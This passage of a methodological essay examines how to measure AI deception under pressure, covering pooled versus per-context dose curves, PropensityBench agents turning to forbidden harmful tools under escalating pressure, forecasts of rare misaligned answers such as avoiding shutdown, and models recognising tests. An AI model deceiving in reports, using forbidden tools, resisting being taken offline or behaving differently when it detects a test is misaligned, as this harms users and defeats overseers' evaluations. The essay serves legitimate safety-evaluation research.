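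The revised test adds a random threshold to the graded family, along with options for skewed outcomes and for noise that differs between concepts. It also extends the two-state family. It fits both families to some of the concepts and compares how well they predict all the outcomes for the remaining concepts. It found two states in none of the 12,000 graded datasets and in 599 of 600 two-state datasets that were chosen to be easy to detect. Its uncertainty intervals were too narrow at half of the graded settings, so it is not yet ready for real data.

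A graded result from this test doesn't rule out step responders. If every concept has a steep curve and its own threshold, the graded family with random thresholds fits well. The two-state family describes runs that fall into different states even when the dose and concept are the same. The test would therefore classify forty contexts that each switch once, at different levels of pressure, as graded. A researcher would have to look at the fitted slopes to see that they switch.

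The variance test also requires a continuous outcome, such as a score for how misleading each report is. It can't use a judge's yes-or-no labels, because their variance is always *R*(1 − *R*), which peaks when half the responses are deceptive, whatever produced them. Checking an analysis on simulated data is easier to transfer. Before paying for 5,600 runs, experimenters can simulate them with known values of *s* and τ and see whether their method recovers those values.

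### Pressure that escalates within a run

Some experimenters raise the pressure during a single run, rather than starting a fresh run for every dose, and record when the model first shows the behavior being tested. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) does this in 5,874 tasks, which combine 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, such as deadlines, financial losses and threats to the agent. The scenarios concern cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers, and AI systems that spread or gain resources. The outcome is whether the agent uses a forbidden tool, which need not involve deception.

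Each agent has a safe tool and a forbidden one, and its instructions describe the harm that the forbidden tool would cause. The safe tool always returns an error, so only the forbidden tool can complete the task. The agent first works without pressure, at level 0, and then receives up to 12 messages of increasing intensity. For example, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour, and the senders change from automated systems to senior executives. The agent has up to 12 turns at each level and keeps its whole history in context. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or has gone through every level.

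Across 12 models, agents used the forbidden tool in an average of 18.6% of tasks without pressure and 46.9% by the end of the full sequence. The share rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of these increases must come from the design, because an agent in the full sequence can fail at any of 13 levels instead of only one.

Suppose pressure has no effect, and an agent has a 10% chance of using the forbidden tool at every level. The chance that it gets through 12 levels without using the tool is 0.9¹², or 28%, so 72% of runs end in failure.

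| After level | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that have failed (%) | 10 | 19 | 34 | 47 | 57 | 65 | 72 |

The cumulative curve rises at every level because a failed run can't recover. The failure rate among the runs that reach each level, which statisticians call the *hazard*, is more informative. Sehwag and colleagues report each model's overall score and the share of its failures that occur at each level, which together give approximate hazards.

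| Failures among runs that reach the level (%) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4 | 28 | 29 | 26 | 19 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37 | 34 | 26 | 16 | 10 | 2 | <1 | <1 |

None of these hazards rises steadily with pressure. A model's failures can occur at a high average level because it resists mild pressure, or because the intensity of the pressure makes little difference to it. Sehwag and colleagues describe GPT-4o as relatively resilient because its cumulative curve rises slowly and its failures occur at an average level of 5.8. A constant 4% chance of failure at each level would produce similar figures, with an average level of 5.4 and a total failure rate of 41%, compared with GPT-4o's 46%.

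Gemini 2.5 Pro's hazards could fall across levels even if more pressure doesn't make it safer. If some tasks are more likely to produce failure than others, they tend to drop out early, so the remaining tasks are more resistant. The model's final scores of 65.5% in biosecurity and 90.5% in self-proliferation suggest that the tasks do differ. If it had a constant 47% chance of failing per level in 79% of the tasks and never failed in the rest, its hazards from level 0 to level 4 would be 37%, 31%, 24%, 17% and 11%. This is close to the observed pattern, although pressure has no effect in this example.

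Dropout of this kind can only lower the hazard from one level to the next, so a rise means something else has changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash's hazard jumps from 4% to 28% at the first pressure message. GPT-4o's rises from 2% at level 3 to 6% at level 6. Thousands of GPT-4o runs are still in progress at those levels, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise.

Pressure may be responsible, but the history changes as well. By level 6, the agent has seen the safe tool fail, received five messages and perhaps refused several times. Repeated failures could make it more willing to use the forbidden tool, while earlier refusals could make it more likely to refuse again. Because every run goes through the first five levels before reaching level 6, the experiment can't separate the effect of the sixth message's intensity from the effect of everything before it.

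For many models, a large share of forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, including over 90% for GPT-4o. This suggests that receiving a message matters, but it is weak evidence about the effect of the message's intensity. A new message also arrives whenever the agent gives up on the task, and GPT-4o gave up at about half of the levels. Because these messages restarted its work, many of its actions would have followed one anyway.

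### Fresh runs at randomly assigned doses

Random assignment removes these problems. The experimenter starts a new run for every sample, draws its pressure level at random and uses only the message for that level. Runs at level 9 then include the same mix of easy and resistant tasks as runs at level 1, and every run has the same number of turns to fail in. The failure rates at each level form an ordinary dose curve, which can fall as well as rise.

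Running each PropensityBench task once at all 13 levels would take 76,362 runs instead of 5,874. But each run would last at most 12 turns instead of 156, so the maximum total number of turns would be the same. The actual total would be higher, because many escalating runs end early.

A severe message at the start of a run may seem implausible to the model, and an experimenter may want to know how the model behaves after repeated setbacks. The experimenter can then start every run with the same prepared history of failed attempts, followed by one message at a randomly chosen level. To study escalation itself, the experimenter can randomly assign runs to receive either 12 increasingly severe messages or the mildest message 12 times. Both groups have the same number of chances to fail, so a difference in their final failure rates would be an effect of the rising pressure.

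Repeating the same escalating task would also help distinguish thresholds from chance. A step responder would fail at the same level every time, unless differences in the history affected the result. If the chance of failure were instead a constant 10% per level, two runs of the same task that both failed would fail at the same level only about 9% of the time. Sehwag and colleagues ran their evaluation three times but published averages and standard deviations, not how closely runs of the same task agreed.

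## Which conclusions a pooled curve can support

Testing every context at every dose can take thousands of runs, so most readers of a deception experiment see only a pooled curve. Its height at a given dose is the probability that one run in a randomly chosen context will be deceptive. Readers often draw conclusions from it about other things, such as a single context, repeated runs, untested doses, or the model apart from its test scenarios.

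### A gentle slope and an undecided model

A pooled deception rate that climbs slowly through 50% does not show whether individual runs at middle doses could go either way. The two hypothetical populations have nearly identical pooled curves, and at dose 5 the model deceives in half of all runs in both. In population B, every context has a deception rate of 50%, so any run could go either way. In population A, about 40% of contexts have a rate below 10% and another 40% have a rate above 90%, so in most contexts the outcome is nearly certain before the run begins.

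The difference matters when someone repeats a run. Suppose the manager asks for the sales report five times at dose 5, each time in a new conversation with the same prompt. If every context has a rate of 50%, the chance of at least one deceptive report is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. If the contexts are step responders, the chance is 50%, because half of the contexts produce a deceptive report every time and the rest never do.

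| Chance of at least one deceptive report (%) | 1 run | 5 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population B, every context at 50% | 50 | 97 | >99.9 |
| Rates spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 50 | 83 | 95 |
| Population A | 50 | 59 | 64 |
| Step responders | 50 | 50 | 50 |

If the five runs instead took place in five randomly chosen contexts, the chance would be 97% in every row. A pooled curve is therefore enough to forecast what happens when many companies each run the agent once, but not when one company runs it many times.

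An observer who doesn't know which context comes next should give even odds of deception in both populations, and "undecided" could describe that observer's position. In population A, however, most of the uncertainty is about the context, and observing a single run removes much of it. After one deceptive report, the next report in the same context has a 91% probability of being deceptive, compared with 50% in population B.

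### Why retries can follow a power law

The effect of retries on an average is clearest in a study of mathematics problems. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, analysed earlier data in which Pythia language models made many independent attempts at 128 problems. If a model solves problem *i* in a share *pᵢ* of its attempts, then

chance that all k attempts fail = (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ

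This chance falls exponentially, by the same proportion with every attempt, and the data for the individual problems followed that pattern. The average over all the problems fell much more slowly, as a power law. (Strictly, the team measured the negative logarithm of the success rate, which is almost equal to the failure rate when failures are rare.)

The table row with evenly spread success rates shows how this happens. In that case, the average chance that *k* attempts all fail is 1/(*k* + 1), which is one in six after five attempts and one in a hundred after 99. Easy problems soon contribute little to this average, and almost all the remaining failures come from problems with very low success rates. Such problems were common on the real benchmark, and for most models even the highest success rates were only around 1% or 10%.

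Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose that near zero the density of success rates is approximately *C p*^(b−1), for some constants *C* and *b*. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp), so for large *k* the average failure rate is about

∫ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(−b)

where Γ(*b*) is a number that depends only on *b*. They also prove the converse under mild conditions. If the average follows a power law with exponent *b*, the density of success rates must have this form near zero.

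This pooled curve can be used to work out how the individual problems' success rates are distributed near zero. The calculation is possible because the attempts are independent, so each problem's curve has a known form and only the distribution of success rates is unknown. No similar rule determines how a context responds to pressure, so the same calculation can't be done for a dose curve.

### Slopes and midpoints

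A model with a flatter pooled curve can be more sensitive within each context. Suppose two models are tested in the same contexts and both have a median threshold of 5. Model X has *s* = 0.2 and τ = 2, while model Y has *s* = 1 and τ = 0.5. X's pooled curve is almost twice as wide as Y's, although its curve in each context is five times as steep.

| Rise in deception rate from dose 4.5 to 5.5 (percentage points) | Model X | Model Y |
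|---|---|---|
| Averaged over all contexts | 20 | 35 |
| In a context with threshold 5 | 99 | 38 |

X can fairly be called "less sensitive" to pressure than Y on average. A company that reduced pressure from 5.5 to 4.5 in all its deployments would prevent fewer deceptive reports with X than with Y. In some of those deployments, however, the same reduction would prevent almost all of X's deceptive reports, so the average doesn't show that pressure has little influence on X in any given deployment.

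The midpoint is a safer statistic, because in the normal model it equals the median threshold whatever the values of *s* and τ, so it can be used to compare two models in the same contexts. But calling it "the model's threshold" is misleading, because thresholds vary between contexts. In population A, only 38% of contexts have a threshold within half a level of the midpoint, and 16% have one below 4. If a company capped the pressure at 4 to stay well below a "threshold" of 5, the model would still deceive in about one run in six at that level.

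Contexts in which the model never deceives also move the midpoint. Suppose they make up 40% of the total, and the thresholds of the other contexts are normally distributed with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The pooled rate then reaches 50% only when five sixths of the other contexts have switched, at a dose of about 6. If the model never deceived in more than half of all contexts, the pooled rate would never reach 50%, even though the remaining contexts would switch at the same doses as before.

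### Rare behaviour in the tail

Experimenters usually choose doses high enough to produce some deception, so estimating the rate under the mild pressure of ordinary use means extending the fitted curve to lower doses. The estimate can then depend heavily on the curve's formula. For a normal curve with midpoint 5 and width 1, the closest logistic curve is within one percentage point at every dose. At dose 1, however, the normal curve implies a rate of about 3 in 100,000 and the logistic curve about 1 in 900. An experiment between doses 3 and 7 could hardly tell the two curves apart.

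Neither formula accounts for a few unusual contexts. If the model deceived at every dose in one context in a thousand, the pooled rate at dose 1 would be at least 1 in 1,000, and the rest of the curve would look the same.

Researchers can still predict rare behaviour to some extent if they measure the rate in each context and concentrate on the highest rates. Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as avoiding being taken offline. They then used small samples, in which no prompt made the misaligned answer more likely than the alternative, to forecast how many of the remaining prompts would.

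Their method converts each prompt's rate *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and uses only the ten highest scores in the sample. According to extreme value theory, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score should be close to a straight line at the highest scores. They fitted that line and extended it to make forecasts. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts from the ten highest scores were typically wrong by a factor of about 11, while those from the normal distribution were wrong by a factor of more than 12,000.

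A forecast that is off by a factor of 11 has a large error, but it is much more useful than one that is off by a factor of 12,000. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the sample, and Jones and colleagues point out that answers to multiple-choice questions might not match behaviour in open-ended tasks. They didn't vary the level of pressure, so the method would have to be repeated at each level.

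Even an accurate pooled rate doesn't show how deception is distributed across contexts. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that the model always deceives in one context out of 10,000, or that it deceives once in 10,000 runs in every context. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes a similar distinction between failures that depend on the input and failures that arise by chance when a model answers one fixed input many times. A developer who found the single bad context could fix or block it, but if the deception were spread evenly, there would be no such context to find.

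### When the mix of contexts changes

A company that tests an agent in spring and again in autumn can get pooled curves with different shapes even if no update has changed the model. The next table gives an example. In both seasons, when the model writes internal reports, half the contexts switch at dose 7 and half at dose 8. When it writes investor reports, they switch at doses 3 and 4. Internal reports made up 80% of the test contexts in spring but only 20% in autumn.

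| Deception rate (%) at dose | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reports | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Investor reports | 0 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Spring, pooled | 0 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Autumn, pooled | 0 | 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 | 100 |

The pooled rate at dose 4 rises from 20% to 80%, and the jump moves from the right side of the curve to the left. The mix could also change along a single curve. If the experimenters used the autumn mix at dose 4 and the spring mix at dose 6, the rate would fall from 80% to 20% as the pressure rose, even though the model would not become more honest in any context.

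The company can correct for this by recording the kind of context and applying the same weights in spring and autumn. The two curves are then identical. If they still differed, that would be evidence that the model had changed, or that the contexts within one of the two groups had changed.

Shifts like this also affect real deployments. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, studied about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including deceiving users about the use of tools. For a typical kind, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than it changed from one model to the next. OpenAI updated system prompts and made other adjustments during that time, so changes in users' requests can't explain all of this variation.

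A second comparison isolates the effect of the conversations. The team had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period and from that of an earlier model, GPT-5.2. The rates of all 20 kinds of misbehaviour differed by at most a factor of about 2.5 between the two sets. So a change in the mix of conversations can more than double a rate, but it isn't a plausible explanation for a much larger change between these two models.

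### Population-averaged and subject-specific effects

Statisticians have long asked whether to start from the pooled curve or from the individual curves behind it. In 1988, Zeger, Liang and Albert distinguished *subject-specific* effects from *population-averaged* effects. A subject-specific effect is the change in one subject's outcome when the dose changes, and a population-averaged effect is the change in the average outcome over all subjects. For deception, the subjects are contexts, or whatever else the researcher takes the responders to be. UCSD Psychology's *Marginal vs Conditional Effects* applies the first kind of effect to an observation from a known group and the second to an observation chosen at random from the population.

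*To GEE or Not to GEE* (Hubbard, Ahern and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a study of whether crime discourages people from walking. In a logistic regression, the subject-specific effect is the change in the odds that residents walk regularly if crime rises in their own neighbourhood. The population-averaged effect compares the share of people who walk in high-crime and low-crime neighbourhoods. The two effects are equal in a linear model but differ in a logistic one, and this difference is the flattening described by the slope formula.

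The size of a subject-specific effect depends on which differences the analyst allows for, so there is no single real effect of which the population average is a diluted version. *Will the real subject-specific odds ratio please stand up?*, a short set of statistical notes, makes this point satirically with an imaginary trial of an anti-smoking programme. Allowing for differences between people gives one subject-specific effect. People attended in groups, and allowing for differences between groups as well makes the effect larger. Each group also had its own doctor, and allowing for differences between doctors makes it larger again. The population-averaged effect stays the same throughout.

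Deception experiments have the same layers. Suppose that one level of pressure adds 1.94 to the log-odds of deception for one persona in one scenario, and that personas and scenarios each shift the log-odds with a standard deviation of 2. The slope formula then gives an effect of about 1.26 after averaging over personas, and 1.00 after averaging over scenarios as well. At the other extreme, a single sample with a fixed random number is a perfect step responder. The advice to measure the responder itself therefore needs to specify which layer counts as the responder. A sensible choice is the smallest unit that an experimenter can hold fixed and test again at another dose, which at present is usually one context.

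### The case for starting with single contexts

The main argument for starting with single-context curves is that steepness is a property of the individual responder. If a paper reports that a model becomes gradually more deceptive under pressure, readers will expect a gradual change when they increase the pressure in their own deployment. Only single-context curves can support that expectation. They also show which deployments need attention, and readers can use them to calculate the pooled curve for a new mix of contexts, but cannot recover them from a pooled curve.

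Hubbard and colleagues take the opposite view in their own field. They argue that infinitely many combinations of individual curves and differences between individuals fit the same data, and that larger samples don't narrow the choice. If the analyst assumes the wrong combination, the meaning of the estimated subject-specific effect is unclear. A population average can still usefully describe the data even when the fitted curve is only an approximation.

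This objection is strong when each subject appears at only one dose. In the walking example, every neighbourhood has a single crime rate, so we can't observe how its residents would behave at another. The objection applies equally to a deception study that uses different scenarios at each level of pressure. It is much weaker in a crossed design, where the experimenters run the same context many times at every dose and can read its curve from the raw rates. They don't need assumptions about how contexts differ unless each context has too few runs.

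### The case for the pooled rate

Someone deciding whether to release a model mainly wants to know how often it will deceive people. That frequency is an average over contexts, so a pooled rate is the right quantity if the contexts match real use. Detailed curves from forty invented scenarios could be less useful than one rate from a representative sample of conversations.

Williams and colleagues tested this approach. Before a new model's release, they took conversations with its predecessor, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies that contained misbehavior as their forecast. Over three releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate they later measured in use. For types of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of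 the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused problems before.

Real conversations also avoid a problem with invented scenarios, which a model may recognise as tests. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from every traditional test as tests, compared with only 5.4% of real conversations. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could have different deception curves in the laboratory and in use, however carefully the experimenters measure each context.

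One of the method's forecasts was 21 times too low, mainly because the simulated environment didn't match the real one. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would also probably not appear in a simulation of one million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this limit as a reason to search for rare failures directly.

To forecast deception in deployment, a pooled dose curve, unlike a single deployment rate, also requires each dose to have the same mix of contexts as in the experiment. Experimenters normally test every context at every dose, but in real use some contexts come with more pressure than others. Suppose half of an agent's runs are internal reports and half are investor reports, with the thresholds in the table above, and that half of the runs are at dose 2 and half at dose 6. The pooled curve gives 0% at dose 2 and 50% at dose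 6, so the forecast is a deception rate of 25%. The true rate is 0% if all the investor reports come at dose 2 and all the internal reports at dose 6, and 50% if the doses are swapped. Forecasting from an experiment therefore requires knowing how pressure varies with context in deployment, and having a separate curve for at least each broad kind of context.

Psychologists have studied more generally when averages can represent individuals. Erdfelder, Quevedo Pütter and Schnuerch (2024), in *On aggregation invariance of multinomial processing tree models*, examine models that explain a response by a series of hidden steps. In a memory test, for example, a person recognises a word with probability *D* and otherwise guesses "yes" with probability *g*, so the chance of a "yes" is *D* + (1 − *D*)*g*. If *D* and *g* are uncorrelated between people, the formula also holds for the group's average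 *D* and *g*. A formula that contains a squared probability, such as the chance of remembering two words independently, does not hold for the group average if that probability varies between people, because the average of the squares is then larger than the square of the average.

A pooled deception rate with the right weights is enough to estimate a weighted sum of the rates in different contexts, such as the expected number of deceptive reports next month. The chance of at least one deception in five runs of the same context depends on the fifth power of that context's honesty rate, so estimating it requires the rates for single contexts. Setting a safe limit on pressure for one deployment, listing the contexts to repair, or claiming how abruptly the model responds requires the curves for single contexts. A pooled curve can't replace them, even if it comes from a representative sample of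 contexts.

### What the disposition belongs to

A claim about a disposition also depends on what is supposed to have it. Philosophers have asked a similar question about minds. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) lists several things that could have a language model's mental states, if it has any, including the whole network, the hardware running it at a given moment, the model as it takes part in one conversation, and the personas it enacts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with a virtual entity tied to a single conversation and its memory. Keeling and Street (2026) discuss whether the characters a model simulates, which at least appear to have stable dispositions, have minds.

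Something can have a disposition with much less than a mind, as a fragile glass does. But the candidates for what has the disposition are the same, and each implies a different experiment.

If the disposition belongs to the network, researchers can compare its behaviour across any contexts, because the network is the same in all of them. This view suits developers, who train, release and withdraw whole networks. If the disposition belongs to the Assistant persona, a run in which another character appears is no evidence about it. A deception rate could then rise because the Assistant appeared less often, even if its disposition had not changed, or because it became less honest. Attributing the disposition to the persona is natural under the persona selection model, but researchers then need a way to tell which character wrote each report.

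If the disposition belongs to the model in one conversation, each conversation is a separate individual, like one of Bliss's beetles. An experimenter can still learn something about its response to other doses by copying the conversation just before the manager's message arrives, giving each copy a different level of pressure, and sampling several replies from each. The resulting curve describes that conversation from that point on.

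When researchers discuss what training has produced, the network is the strongest candidate for what has the disposition to deceive. But if its thresholds differ widely between contexts, it is unclear whether it has one disposition or many. One answer is that a stable distribution of thresholds is itself a disposition. Toxicologists call a strain of insects resistant based on its distribution of lethal doses, even though individual insects differ. Similarly, a network could have a stable tendency to deceive in about 20% of contexts of a certain kind at dose 4.

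The objection is that such a distribution depends on the choice of contexts as well as on the network. The agent with internal and investor reports had two very different pooled curves, although the agent itself did not change. The network alone determines its response to each possible context, but somebody else decides which contexts it is given. The 20% is therefore a disposition only relative to a named source of contexts, and only if it also holds in new contexts from that source.

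Williams and colleagues provide some evidence that such tendencies exist. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, so the rates carried over fairly well to these older conversations. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Part of the stability may come from what people ask ChatGPT to do, or from the similarity between successive models, so it can't all be attributed to one network's disposition.

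A distribution of this kind would also be a different disposition from the one a smooth curve usually suggests, which is a gradually increasing willingness to deceive within a situation as pressure rises. A network can deceive in more kinds of situation as pressure rises even if its behaviour in each one is all-or-nothing. A stable average over many situations is therefore not evidence of a gradual change within any of them.
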